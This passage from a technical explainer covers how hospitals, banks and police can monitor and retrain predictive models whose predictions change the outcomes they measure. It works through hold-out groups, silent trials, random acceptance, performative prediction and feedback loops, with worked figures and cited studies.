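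The analyst has to keep the groups apart, because pooling them would give a PPV of 21%. *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention* (2025) points out that a trial's control group gives an unbiased estimate of a model's performance, and works out when bias from the treated patients would lead an analyst to pick the worse of two models. It also considers pausing the intervention for everyone, which would also give clean data. But an established intervention often has its own team, who would have nothing to do during a pause but could keep working if the analyst used a hold-out group instead.

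Patients in the hold-out group still get whatever care doctors would have given them without the prediction. Their outcomes show what happens without the model, which may differ from what would happen without treatment. Because people still make decisions when predictions are withheld, withholding them doesn't reveal the outcomes those decisions hide. The Dane County court withheld scores in half its cases but still couldn't observe how the jailed defendants would have behaved if released.

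A withheld alert must not look like a low score. In the earlier example, a doctor who saw no alert lowered their estimate of a patient's risk from 40% to 12.5%, so a doctor who didn't know about the hold-out might withdraw care. The screen could show "no score available" instead, although staff might then check those patients more closely than they would have without a model. The hospital should also draw the hold-out group from all patients, including those below the threshold. Otherwise, to calculate sensitivity and NPV, it has to assume that the lack of an alert has no effect.

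Several other designs use the same idea:

| Design | What chance decides | Underlying performance? | Effect of using the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent running | Nothing, since staff see no predictions | Yes, until launch | No |
| Standing hold-out group | Whose predictions staff see | Yes | Yes |
| Random acceptance | Which refused people the institution accepts anyway | Yes, where refusals hid the outcomes | No |
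| Randomised predictions | The prediction itself | No | Only whether predictions change outcomes |
| Whole wards or hospitals | Which sites use the model | Yes, if the other sites score patients silently | Yes, including effects on unflagged patients |

### Silent running before launch

In silent running, the model scores real patients in real time, but nobody sees the scores. *DEPLOYR* (Corbin, Maclay and colleagues, 2023) describes software that Stanford Health Care used to run 12 models this way. When a doctor signed an order for a blood test, a model predicted whether the result would fall outside the normal range. The researchers had trained the models on tests from 2015 to 2021, and the silent trial ran from 11 January to 15 February 2023.

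All 12 AUCs were lower in the silent trial than in the retrospective tests, by about 0.05 on average. These are five of them:

| Blood test | AUC on past data | AUC in the silent trial |
|---|---|---|
| Haemoglobin | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| White blood cells | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Sodium | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| Potassium | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Calcium | 0.80 | 0.79 |

Chance could explain some of the smaller drops, and even much of the potassium drop, since the retrospective AUC for potassium could have been anywhere from 0.61 to 0.72. Chance is unlikely to explain the sodium drop. Corbin and colleagues suggest that patients or practice had changed, that some data in the research database weren't available when the order was placed, and that the two systems' data fields didn't match perfectly.

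No doctor saw the predictions, so they can't have caused the drop. This makes the silent trial a better baseline than the retrospective test. If Stanford had launched the sodium model expecting an AUC of 0.79, it might later have blamed drift for a shortfall that was there from the start. The computing cost less than $300, though the staff who connected the systems would have cost far more.

Launching these models would end the clean comparison. They are meant to discourage tests with predictable results, so doctors would skip those tests, and the cases easiest for the models to predict would disappear from the data. Corbin and colleagues built in an option to randomize whether predictions are shown, which would let an analyst reweight the remaining results to recover the models' true performance.

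### What a standing hold-out group costs

A hospital that wants to keep checking its model after launch has to decide how many alerts to withhold. To detect a fall in underlying PPV from 40% to 30% with an 80% chance of success, in a test at the usual 5% significance level, it needs about

[(1.96 × √(0.4 × 0.6) + 0.84 × √(0.3 × 0.7)) / 0.1]² ≈ 180

withheld alerts. At 25 a month, that takes seven months, plus the wait for the last outcomes. Each withheld alert also has a price. If 40% of these patients would deteriorate and acting on an alert averts half of those events, every five withheld alerts lead to one extra deterioration.

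| Alerts withheld per month | Months to reach 180 | Extra deteriorations per month |
|---|---|---|
| 10 (2%) | 18 | 2 |
| 25 (5%) | 7 | 5 |
| 50 (10%) | 4 | 10 |
| 100 (20%) | 2 | 20 |

A larger group lets the hospital detect the fall sooner, but the monthly loss continues for as long as the group exists, even if the model never gets worse.

Detecting a model's decline late also harms patients. With 475 alerts shown each month, staff avert 95 deteriorations if PPV is 40% and about 71 if it is 30%. If repairing the model would restore its accuracy, each month of delay results in about 24 more deteriorations. Withholding 25 alerts a month for five years results in about 300 more, so the withheld group would have to bring repairs forward by about a year in total to prevent as many deteriorations as it causes. A more effective treatment wouldn't change this, because it would raise both figures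 in the same proportion. The withheld group is easier to justify if the model is likely to decline more than once, or if nobody yet knows whether acting on the alerts helps.

### The best size for refitting a model

Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2025), in *Holdout Sets for Safe Predictive Model Updating*, calculate the best size for a different purpose, which is to supply clean data for refitting the model. If N people pass through the system between updates and n of them are in the hold-out group, the expected total cost is

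ℓ(n) = k₁n + k₂(n)(N − n)

Here k₁ is the average loss per person without a score, such as the chance of the event, and k₂(n) is the average loss per person scored by a model fitted to n people. Increasing n leaves more people without a score but lowers k₂(n) for everyone else.

Suppose 2% of people would have the event if staff used a perfect model, and 3% would without any model. A model fitted to n people adds 10/n to the 2%, which is one percentage point for 1,000 people and a tenth of a point for 10,000. With N = 100,000, the events beyond the unavoidable 2% are:

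| Size of hold-out group | Extra events in the group | Extra events among everyone else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 50 | 190 | 240 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 90 | 190 |
| 20,000 | 200 | 40 | 240 |

The best size is 10,000. When the excess cost falls in proportion to 1/n, as it does here, the best size grows with the square root of the population size N. A population four times as large needs a group only twice as large, so a national health service can withhold a much smaller share of its predictions than a single hospital.

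Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues apply the formula to a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure during pregnancy that aspirin can help prevent. They assume that the model is updated every five years, with 400,000 pregnancies between updates, and that doctors give aspirin to the 10% of women at highest risk. The best hold-out group has about 12,700 women. Their risk of pre-eclampsia is 2.35%, compared with 2.03% for women scored by the refitted model, so the group would have about 41 extra cases over the five years. If no women got a score, the whole population would have about 1,240 more cases than under this plan.

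They didn't have the original patient data, so they used a synthetic dataset to estimate how accuracy improves with more data. A second method gave a best size of about 13,300 with nearly the same number of cases, which suggests that the exact figure matters little as long as it is roughly right.

The plan is less suitable for monitoring because it withholds scores only towards the end of each five-year period, to keep the refitting data recent. If the score got worse in the first year, nobody would learn this from the hold-out group for several years. Withholding scores from the same number of women evenly over the five years would mean about 210 a month, but some of the data would then be nearly five years old at the next refit.

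The formula also assumes that the size of the hold-out group doesn't affect how its members are treated. But doctors might learn from the scores which features signal danger and apply that knowledge to hold-out patients. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues regard such lasting changes as part of ordinary drift, which is reasonable if the aim is to predict risk under current practice. However, comparing the two groups would then understate how much the model had helped.

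### Random acceptance of refused cases

A bank doesn't learn whether the applicants it refuses would have repaid their loans. Hiding scores from loan officers wouldn't necessarily lead them to approve more of these applicants. The bank can instead randomly approve a few applicants it would otherwise refuse.

In the earlier example, the bank accepted 600 of 1,000 applicants, of whom 30 defaulted, and the default rate among all applicants could have been anywhere from 3% to 43%. Suppose the bank now also lends to 20 of the 400 refused applicants, chosen by lottery, and four default. Each of the 20 represents 20 refused applicants, so an estimated 80 of the 400 would default, for an overall rate of 11%. Because the sample is small, the plausible range is still about 5% to 20%. A bank with ten times as many applicants and the same policy could narrow the range to between 9% and 13%.

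A lottery picks applicants at random, whereas officers making exceptions pick people who seem safer than their scores suggest. Applicants needn't all have the same chance. The bank could accept 10% of those just below its cut-off and 1% of those far below, then count each accepted applicant as 10 or 100 people, respectively. Everyone still has some chance of a loan (positivity), and the bank makes fewer of its riskiest loans. It should offer these borrowers its standard rate, since a higher rate could cause some of the defaults it is trying to measure.

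Hospitals can do something similar by testing a random 5% of the patients whom doctors would not have tested. This is cheap and nearly harmless for blood tests but would be hard to justify for biopsies.

### Testing whether predictions affect outcomes

Before building a monitoring system, an institution might ask whether predictions affect its outcomes. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, propose a test that could answer this before anyone has trained a model. For each case, a coin toss decides whether the people involved see a prediction of "event" or "no event". The analyst then compares the event rates in the two groups.

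Predictions from an expert or an existing model would not work here. People predicted to have an event would have more events simply because they were already at higher risk.

If α₀ is the event rate after a prediction of "no event" and α₁ the rate after a prediction of "event", they estimate the minimum number of people per group as

N = χ² × [2(α₀ + α₁) − (α₀ + α₁)²] / [2(α₀ − α₁)²]

where χ² is 3.841 for a test at the 5% level. With rates of 20% and 15%, N is 3.841 × 0.5775 / 0.005, or about 444.

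A standard calculation for a trial with 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, gives about 900 people per group. Gower-Winter and Krempl's formula gives half that number because it finds the group size at which the chi-square statistic, calculated from expected counts, just reaches 3.841. Real counts vary around the expected ones, so with 444 people per group the statistic falls short about half the time, and the test misses a real effect. Since 3.841 is 1.96², replacing it with (1.96 + 0.84)², or 7.84, gives 80% power and raises the group size to about 905. Anyone planning such a test should roughly double the published figure.

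With a limited number of people, some differences between two groups' outcome rates are too small to detect. Gower-Winter and Krempl call these combinations of rates "regions of indistinguishability". If one group's rate is 20% and each group has 100 people, the region covers rates from about 10% to 32% in the other group. With 1,000 people per group, it shrinks to between about 17% and 24%. Even a difference at the edge of the region has only a 50% chance of being detected, so failing to find an effect with 100 people per group is very little evidence that there is none.

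They tried the test on records from ZOZOTOWN, a Japanese fashion website that had placed some recommended items at random on the page. An item's position, left or right, stood in for the prediction, and clicks were the outcome. They found an effect in the men's section (p = 0.014) but not in the women's (p = 0.87). The men's effect was so small that the test detected it in only 52% of random samples of 100,000. The analogy to prediction is also loose, since a shopper who sees an item on the left hasn't received a prediction.

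The basic test can also miss effects that cancel out. If a prediction of "event" lowers the rate from 20% to 10% for half of the patients and raises it from 20% to 30% for the other half, their overall rate is still 20%, the same as in the comparison group. The test also requires reliable outcomes that arrive in time, and it doesn't measure any model's accuracy. A hospital can't assign predictions of critical illness at random, so the test suits settings such as recommendations, where a wrong prediction does little harm.

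### Assigning whole wards or hospitals

Randomising individual patients works poorly when they compete for the same staff. If a nurse visits flagged patients first, patients in the hold-out group wait longer than they would have without the model, and some may deteriorate. The comparison then exaggerates the model's benefit. Randomising whole wards avoids this, because nurses on a control ward see no alerts. Those nurses also can't learn from alerts which kinds of patients the model tends to flag and apply that knowledge to hold-out patients.

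Patients on the same ward share staff and routines, so their outcomes resemble each other and each extra patient adds less information. The number of patients needed rises by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of patients per ward and ρ is the share of the variation in outcomes that comes from differences between wards. With 100 patients per ward and a ρ of only 0.02, the factor is about 3. A comparison that would take 900 individually assigned patients per group would then take about 2,700, or 27 wards per group. Most hospitals don't have that many, so trials of this kind usually need several hospitals.

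In a stepped-wedge trial, sites adopt the model one after another in random order. Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management*, cite a trial in Wales in which primary care sites adopted a model that predicts emergency admissions this way. Every site eventually gets the model, which can make the trial easier to accept. But because more sites use the model in later months, the analyst has to separate its effect from other changes over time. Once the last site has adopted it, no comparison group remains, so the trial can't be used to detect later drift.

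### The ethical objection

If the hospital withholds a patient's alert, the patient may deteriorate when staff could have prevented it. In the example, that happens to five people a month, none of whom agreed to it. Doctors have a duty to use the available information to help the patient they are treating, and the hospital is deliberately withholding some of that information from them.

Researchers running trials usually answer this by pointing to uncertainty. If nobody knows whether acting on the alerts helps, patients in the hold-out group aren't knowingly losing anything, and they avoid the side effects of unnecessary treatment. This is a good argument at launch, since few clinical models have been tested for their effect on patients. Chislett and colleagues argue that it doesn't work for a standing hold-out group, because once the hospital knows the model helps, the uncertainty is gone,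 and if the model doesn't help, the hospital should stop using it.

A stopping rule has the same difficulty. The hospital could agree to end the hold-out if patients in it do much worse than the others. After four months, 40 of the 100 patients whose alerts were withheld would have deteriorated, compared with 20% of the rest, a difference of about four standard errors. Most stopping rules would end the hold-out at that point. The hospital would have shown that its alerts work, but it would lose its comparison group just when successful treatment makes the ordinary record misleading.

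Keeping the group small limits the number of people harmed. Drawing lots again for every alert spreads the risk so that nobody goes without alerts for long, but the expected number of deteriorations stays the same. Where staff already have more alerts than they can handle, a lottery may do little additional harm. If a team can respond to only 475 of 500 alerts, 25 patients will go without a response anyway. Choosing those patients by lot is fairer than taking alerts in order of arrival, though it could be worse than letting an experienced nurse decide.

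The remaining reply is that an unmonitored or badly updated model also harms people, and may harm many more of them. Chislett and colleagues say that not updating a model, updating it without a hold-out group and updating it with one each violate some ethical principle, so the harms have to be weighed against each other. This is difficult because the harms tend to grow together. When patients have more to lose by going without a score, they also have more to lose by getting an inaccurate one.

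Asking for volunteers respects patients' choices, but volunteers tend to differ from everyone else, which biases the comparison. Random selection without consent avoids that bias but reduces trust somewhat, especially if patients find out later. Assigning whole hospitals means doctors treat everyone in the same place alike, but makes a patient's care depend on where they live.

Chislett and colleagues think a hold-out group could be defensible for SPARRA, which predicts the risk of an emergency hospital admission within a year for patients in Scotland. Family doctors can look up the scores, but the scores are a small part of their decisions, and any harm from withholding them is unlikely to be immediate. Chislett and colleagues reject a hold-out group for the Epic Sepsis Model, with or without patients' consent. That model scores hospital patients every 15 minutes, a missed case can be fatal,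 and the patients are too vulnerable to give proper consent.

The argument about sepsis assumes that the alerts help. A model that misses 67% of cases, as a widely used one did in the external validation mentioned earlier, might help very little or distract staff from other patients. That would be a reason to run a closely supervised trial before relying on the alerts, but it wouldn't justify a permanent hold-out group once the trial had shown a benefit.

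### When withholding is not an option

Some institutions won't accept even one preventable death caused by a missing score, which makes k₁ infinite in the formula of Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues and the best hold-out size zero. With no hold-out set, a hospital in this position can't directly measure what would have happened without the model. It has to estimate underlying PPV from treatment records and an assumed treatment effect, and it can't be sure whether the model or the staff caused a change in those records.

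A hospital can estimate an alert's effect without withholding any alerts that staff would normally see, by comparing patients just above and just below the alert threshold. Suppose the threshold is a score of 25%, and 24% of patients just below it deteriorate, compared with 15% of those just above. The two groups are nearly alike except for the alert, so the alert probably averted about 9 deteriorations per 100 patients. This method is called regression discontinuity. *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction* notes that researchers have explored it for statin prescriptions and for care after hospital discharge. However, the method shows the effect only near the threshold. Patients with a score of 70% might benefit far more or not at all, and the hospital has no similar patients without an alert to compare them with.

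The hospital can also run a replacement model silently before switching to it, which could reveal faulty data connections. This would not reliably measure the new model's accuracy, because staff would still be acting on the old model's alerts. If the new model also flagged a patient whose deterioration they prevented, its prediction would count as a false alarm.

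## Retraining on data the model has shaped

Institutions usually retrain a model on recent data once they have confirmed that it has got worse. This works well when the decline has an outside cause and nobody has acted on the predictions. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* tested a model, fitted to data from 2016 and 2017, on emergency patients from the following six years. Without retraining, its average AUC was 0.875. Retraining every six months raised that to 0.893, and retraining every three months was no better, at 0.892.

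Those predictions were part of a simulation, so they couldn't have changed anyone's care. When a hospital uses the model, its recent data also contain the effects of the model's alerts. Retraining on that data can make a good model worse or cause a bad model's errors to persist.

### Retraining as a repeated step

In the framework from the first section, D(θ) stands for the data that result when an institution uses model θ. Perdomo and colleagues judge a model by its performative risk, the average loss on the data it brings about:

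PR(θ) = E over Z ~ D(θ) of ℓ(Z; θ)

Z is one person's features and outcome, ℓ is the loss (a penalty for error, such as the squared difference between prediction and outcome), and E is the average. The model θ appears twice because it both makes the predictions and changes the data.

Ordinary retraining ignores the second effect. The institution collects data under its current model, θ_t, and picks the model that would have done best on those data:

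θ_{t+1} = the θ that minimises E over Z ~ D(θ_t) of ℓ(Z; θ)

Perdomo and colleagues call this repeated risk minimisation. A model is performatively stable if the step returns the same model.

Their simplest example is a biased coin, but it could also describe a bank with two kinds of borrower, safe (x = 1) and risky (x = −1), in equal numbers. The model predicts that a borrower will repay with probability 1/2 + θx. The true probability is

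1/2 + μx + εθx

where μ is the real difference between the two kinds and ε is the strength of the model's influence. For instance, borrowers with good predictions might get cheaper loans, which are easier to repay. With μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.2, retraining sets the next θ to 0.2 + 0.2 × the current θ:

| Model | θ | Predicted repayment, safe / risky | Actual repayment, safe / risky | Average squared error |
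|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 50% / 50% | 70% / 30% | 0.2500 |
| First retraining | 0.2 | 70% / 30% | 74% / 26% | 0.1940 |
| Second | 0.24 | 74% / 26% | 74.8% / 25.2% | 0.1886 |
| Third | 0.248 | 74.8% / 25.2% | 75% / 25% | 0.1877 |
| Stable, μ/(1 − ε) | 0.25 | 75% / 25% | 75% / 25% | 0.1875 |
| Best, μ/(1 − 2ε) | 0.333 | 83.3% / 16.7% | 76.7% / 23.3% | 0.1833 |

The stable model is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't have the lowest error. The model with the lowest error exaggerates the difference between the two kinds of borrower, which leads them to behave more differently and makes repayment easier to predict. If the bank retrained this model, it would get θ = 0.267, and further retraining would move θ back towards 0.25.

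"Best" here means only the lowest prediction error. Under the best model, 23.3% of risky borrowers repay, compared with 25% under the stable model and 30% if the bank gives everyone the same prediction. A bank that minimised performative risk would push risky borrowers into default because that makes them more predictable.

### Why retraining can settle down

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model if εβ/γ is less than 1. The three symbols measure different things:

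| Symbol | Meaning | In the coin example |
|---|---|---|
| ε, sensitivity | How far the data can move when the model changes by one unit | 0.2 |
| β, smoothness | How much the slope of the loss can change when the data move by one unit | 2 |
| γ, strong convexity | How quickly the slope of the loss increases away from its lowest point | 2 |

The distance between two datasets is the earth mover's distance, the smallest average shift per case needed to turn one into the other.

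If two models are a distance d apart, the data they give rise to differ by at most εd, so the slopes of their average losses differ by at most βεd at any point. Each slope is zero at the lowest point of its own curve and changes by at least γ for every unit away from it. The two lowest points, which are the retrained models, are therefore at most (εβ/γ)d apart. When εβ/γ is below 1, retraining always brings two models closer together, and repeated retraining converges to the same model from any starting point. In the coin example the factor is 0.2, so three rounds of retraining shrink the distance from the stable model from 0.25 to 0.05, then 0.01, then 0.002.

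Perdomo and colleagues also show that the stable and best models are at most 2Lε/γ apart, where L is the most the loss can change when the data move by one unit. This bound can be loose. For the coin it is 0.4, while the actual gap is 0.083.

"Performative Prediction" reports a test of retraining on credit records for 18,357 people, with simulated applicants who could change three features, such as how many credit lines they had open. Retraining settled within a few rounds when applicants responded weakly and failed to settle when they responded strongly. A slower version, which adjusts the model a little each time instead of refitting it, also settled when responses were weak, although none of the tested response strengths met the condition that guarantees it will settle. Retraining may therefore still settle for an institution that doesn't meet the condition. The paper's guarantee for finite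 samples is of little practical use, because the number of cases it requires grows exponentially with the number of features.

Most modern models don't satisfy the strong convexity condition. In *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks*, Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel (2023) instead assume that people respond to a model's predictions, not its parameters. This is more realistic, since two networks with different parameters can give everyone the same score. The loss then needs to be strongly convex only in the prediction, which is true of squared error. But they need a stricter limit on how the data can change. For example, a new model can't produce kinds of cases that were impossible under the old one.

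### When it never settles

Suppose the invented hospital's alerted patients have a 40% risk of deteriorating without treatment, staff treat anyone with a score of at least 25%, and treatment prevents half the cases of deterioration. The hospital retrains the model every year on the previous year's records.

| Year | Score | Do staff treat them? | Deteriorations per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | Yes | 200 |
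| 2 | 20% | No | 400 |
| 3 | 40% | Yes | 200 |
| 4 | 20% | No | 400 |

No score is stable, because any score of 25% or more leads to a recorded rate of 20%, and any lower score leads to a rate of 40%. Perdomo and colleagues give an abstract version in which the model alternates between 0 and 1 forever. The threshold causes this instability. A tiny change in the score across it can cause a large change in the data, so no finite ε describes the response.

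Pooling all past years only slows the process. If the hospital starts with one year of data from before deployment, the score falls from 40% to 30%, 27%, 25% and then 24%, at which point staff stop treating these patients. More of them deteriorate the next year, which pushes the score back above 25%. In the long run, these patients go untreated about one year in four.

The theory's assumption of a fixed response also means that the population reacts to each model as if it were the first, as Kehrenberg and colleagues point out. In practice, a default caused by last year's interest rate stays on the borrower's credit file and lowers next year's score.

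The stable model changes when the response changes. Suppose borrowers in the coin example stop responding, so that ε drops from 0.2 to 0. The stable θ is now 0.2, and one retraining finds it. But if ε switches between 0.2 and 0 every period, each new model fits the previous period's response. θ then alternates between 0.2 and 0.24, and the predictions are off by 4 percentage points in every period. Retraining more often than the response changes would help, as long as outcomes arrive quickly enough.

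An assessor can check whether a model is stable by retraining it on data it has shaped and seeing whether the result is the same model. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that no such check can show whether a model is the best one, because that requires comparing it with every other model on the data each would produce.

Passing the stability test is little evidence that a model is beneficial. If the radiotherapy hospital retrains its model after deployment, it still withholds treatment from patients with fast tumours, and the next retraining produces the same model. That model is stable and calibrated, but using it leads to 100 additional deaths per 1,000 patients. The ECMO model described by Balcarcel and colleagues becomes stable in the same way, when its predicted survival reaches 0%.

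### Retraining on accepted cases only

So far the institution has seen everyone's outcome. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, study what happens when a bank retrains only on the applicants it accepted. They show that retraining once can move the model as far from the right one as the range of possible models allows, even if applicants don't respond to the model.

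In one example, 90% of applicants have x = −1, 10% have x = 1, and all of them would repay. The model predicts repayment with probability 1/(1 + e^(−θx)), where θ can be anything from 0 to a maximum B, and the bank accepts applicants whose predicted probability is at least 50%. With complete data, the best choice is θ = 0, which predicts a 50% chance of repayment for everyone. With any positive θ, the bank accepts only the applicants with x = 1. They all repay, so retraining on their outcomes raises θ to B. If B is 5, the new model predicts a 99.3% chance of repayment for the accepted 10% and a 0.7% chance for the other 90%.

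This example is deliberately extreme. The model cannot represent everyone as a good borrower, and even the right θ gives badly wrong predictions for people who all repay. A model with one more parameter would have avoided this problem. But the example shows that more retraining doesn't help, because the accepted applicants always repay and so the bank's records contain nothing that would bring θ back down.

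Valdrighi and colleagues' solution uses the features of refused applicants, which the bank does have. For each of them, it needs a lower limit l and an upper limit u on the probability of repaying. If the loss would be ℓ₁ should the applicant repay and ℓ₀ should they default, the expected loss is ℓ₀ + p(ℓ₁ − ℓ₀), where p is the unknown probability. This is a straight line in p, so the worst case is always at l or u. Their worst-case loss is a smooth curve lying just above the larger of the two:

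ℓ₀ + log(e^(l(ℓ₁ − ℓ₀)) + e^(u(ℓ₁ − ℓ₀)))

The bank uses the ordinary loss for accepted applicants and this loss for the rest. If it knows only that an applicant's chance of repaying is between 0% and 100%, the prediction with the lowest worst-case loss is 50%. If it can narrow the range to between 10% and 30%, that prediction is about 21%. In the two-point example, even the widest range keeps θ at about 0.11 instead of 5.

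The distance between this retrained model and the one the bank would get with complete data is at most

κ = (R/γ) × the average of (u − l), counting accepted applicants as zero

where R is the largest possible size of an applicant's features. Over many retrainings, the distance from the true stable model ends up at no more than κ/(1 − εβ/γ). Suppose R/γ is 5, the bank refuses 40% of applicants, and the limits are 10 percentage points apart. Then κ is 5 × 0.4 × 0.1, or 0.2, and if εβ/γ is one half, the long-run distance is at most 0.4. With limits of 0% and 100% it would be 4. The result doesn't guarantee that the model settles, only that it stays within this distance.

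To set limits on a refused applicant's chance of repaying, the bank can look at the most similar applicants it has accepted. It also needs to know how quickly the chance of repaying can change as applicants become less similar. If it can change by at most 15 percentage points per unit of credit score, and accepted applicants one unit away repay 60% of the time, the refused applicant's chance is between 45% and 75%. But a bank with a strict cut-off can't learn that rate of change from accepted applicants alone. In one experiment, Valdrighi and colleagues estimated it from a small number of randomly accepted applicants, so the method still benefits from accepting some applicants at random.

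In a simulation of 400 rounds of lending to 100,000 applicants, based on American credit scores, the average width of the limits fell to about 8 percentage points. The robust method came closer to the true stable model than any other method tested. One method, designed for selective labels in a fixed population, diverged. Another reused data from earlier models and did no better than retraining on accepted applicants alone.

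The robust method also worked when the researchers gave it the wrong rate of change. The model ended up 0.21 from the stable one with the correct rate, 0.28 with a rate 50% too high, and 0.16 with a rate 50% too low. The average loss was 0.336 in every case, so these differences hardly affected the predictions. In these main experiments, an applicant's chance of repaying depended only on their features. A bank whose interest rates cause defaults also has the problem of masked outcomes.

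### When the model chooses where to look

Police software that predicts where crime will occur can get trapped in a similar way. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign and Friedler, 2017) models a system that sends officers to places where more crimes have been discovered, then learns from the crimes those officers discover. The paper proves that such a system can keep sending police to the same neighbourhoods regardless of the true crime rate.

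Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020) explain in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* that the proof uses a Pólya urn, which holds coloured balls and gains more of a colour when that colour is drawn. Each colour stands for a neighbourhood. The ball drawn decides where the police go, and a crime discovered there adds another ball of the same colour. If one neighbourhood has even slightly more crime, it eventually gets all the police.

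Monthly retraining can quickly turn a small difference in crime between neighbourhoods into a large difference in patrols. Suppose police would discover 12 crimes a month in neighbourhood A if every patrol went there, and 10 in B if every patrol went there. They start with half the patrols in each neighbourhood. Every month, the retrained model divides the patrols in proportion to the crimes discovered the month before, so the ratio of patrols in A to patrols in B grows by 20% a month. A gets 90% of the patrols after a year and 99% after two, although it has only 55% of the crime.

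Crimes reported by residents reduce this effect, because residents can report them no matter where the police patrol. If residents also report 12 crimes a month in A and 10 in B, A's share of patrols settles at 57%, which is much better than 99% but still above 55%. This agrees with Ensign and Friedler's finding that reports weaken the loop without removing it.

"Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing" shows that a city can prevent the loop by changing the data it feeds into the software. One way is to reweight the data, as described in the section on estimation. If area A gets 80% of the patrols and area B gets 20%, police discover 9.6 crimes in A and 2 in B. Dividing these counts by the shares of patrols, 0.8 and 0.2, recovers the original 12 and 10. This fails if B gets no patrols, so the city has to keep sending a few there.

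### Retraining on altered outcomes

The hospital that alternated between scores of 40% and 20% had a record for every patient, but treatment had altered some of the outcomes. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020) is named after this problem, which can also occur without a sharp treatment threshold. Suppose staff treat these patients in proportion to their score, all of them at 40% and half of them at 20%. Treatment still averts half the events among treated patients, so the recorded rate is 40% minus half the score. Repeated retraining moves the score from 40% to 20%, 30%, 25% and 27.5%, and it eventually settles at 26.7%.

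The final score matches the recorded rate, so a calibration check would show no problem. But staff now treat only two-thirds of these patients, and 267 in every 1,000 deteriorate, compared with 200 if the hospital had kept the original model. The retrained model predicts more accurately what will happen while it is in use, but using it leads to 67 more deteriorations per 1,000 patients.

Retraining can also raise scores. Adam and colleagues study models that predict death in intensive care, where a wrong prediction might cause a death by leading doctors to give only palliative care. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients would die whatever the doctors did, and the model also predicts death for 180 of the other 900, a false positive rate of 20%. If doctors follow every prediction, the database records 280 deaths. The developer retrains the model on these records and sets its threshold to flag 20% of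 the recorded survivors. If the model has also learned to flag patients like the 180, it will flag 324 of every 900 patients who could survive, or 36%. Another round of retraining raises this to 49%.

Adam and colleagues simulated retraining on data the model had shaped, using records from 31,269 intensive care patients, about 10% of whom died. The false positive rate kept rising with repeated updates while AUC stayed the same. The model still ranked patients in the same order, so a threshold with the original false positive rate still existed, but the developer couldn't find it using corrupted outcomes. An institution that approves each retrained model on its AUC would miss the rise in false positives.

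The harm depended on how the developers retrained:

- Updating only on the latest data, with a single small adjustment each time, raised the false positive rate fastest.
- Refitting on the past year's data was also among the worst methods, although an earlier study of the same hospital had found it the best when there was no feedback.
- Refitting on all the data, including those from before deployment, raised the rate more slowly.

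Without feedback, a model that the researchers updated every year did much better than one fitted to the first two years of data and never changed, but with feedback the updated model did worse.

False positives also rose more slowly when the simulated doctors followed the predictions only sometimes. In another version, doctors trusted a model less as its false positive rate rose. This helped with one type of model but not with a random forest, which combines many decision trees. The doctors judged each model by its errors on the original training data. The random forest's rising threshold made it look better on that data, so they trusted it more.

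These simulations are a worst case, as Adam and colleagues say. At full trust, every patient the model wrongly predicts will die does die, and no prediction saves anyone.

In *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022) used data from 130,000 patients in two hospital systems to simulate the opposite effect, in which correct warnings prevent deaths. In the retraining scenario, they divided the records into ten periods, fitted a model to one period, used it in the next and then retrained it. They varied the share of correctly predicted deaths that staff prevented, which corresponds to h in the first section. After each retraining, they set the threshold to catch 90% of recorded deaths.

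| | No deaths prevented | 5% prevented | 50% prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average specificity over all retrainings | 60% | 48% | 41% |
| False alarms among 900 survivors | 360 | 468 | 531 |

Surprisingly, preventing 5% of deaths did more damage than raising that share from 5% to 50%. These figures don't support Vaid and colleagues' claim that the loss is directly proportional to how much staff use the model and how well it works. A likely reason is that the simulation also included deaths from neglect. It assumed that 1% of the patients whom the model correctly called safe died because staff paid them less attention.

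Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients would die, and the model catches 90 of them and correctly classifies 540 others as safe. Preventing 5% of the 90 deaths removes between four and five deaths, while neglecting 1% of the 540 adds between five and six. The threshold then catches only 85% of recorded deaths, compared with 89.5% with prevention alone. The developer has to lower the threshold a long way to reach the neglected patients because their scores were low. Vaid and colleagues report that retraining also harms the model with little or no neglect, but the figures in the table include both effects.

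The same study reported the losses described in the first section from building a death model after a kidney injury model. Even at the lowest setting, where the kidney model had prevented only 18 of the 1,074 deaths in the death model's training data, the death model's specificity fell from 63% to 58%. This suggests that a developer should ask which other models were in use when the data were collected, even if none of them predicted the same outcome.

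Not every model has this problem. Vaid and colleagues point out that treatment can't change a diagnosis that was already true when the doctor collected the data. A model that recognises fractures on X-rays can therefore be retrained on later X-rays, whatever doctors did about the earlier ones. Its use could still distort the data for other models, for example if it led to faster care for patients with the worst fractures.

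### Comparing the remedies

The remedies differ in which outcomes they trust. Take the version of year two at the invented hospital where staff kept acting on alerts. The 1,000 alerted patients had an underlying risk of 30%, staff averted half the events, and the hospital recorded 150. The model still gives these patients a score of 40%, from before the decline. A new model should say 30%, but the result depends on the method:

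| Method | New score | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the model alone | 40% | Little change since the last fit |
| Retrain on all records | 15% | Staff having no effect on outcomes |
| Retrain on a 5% hold-out group | 30%, plus or minus 13 points | Withholding 50 alerts a year |
| Correct for treatment | 30%, or 25% to 38% if staff avert between 40% and 60% of events | A good estimate of the treatment effect |
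| Use a worst-case loss | 54% | Treatment never causing deterioration |

The worst-case loss performs badly here because staff treated everyone, so the underlying risk could be anywhere from 15% to 100%. Valdrighi and colleagues designed it for missing outcomes and show that it works well when this range is narrow. It is better suited to a bank that has accepted many applicants similar to those it refused.

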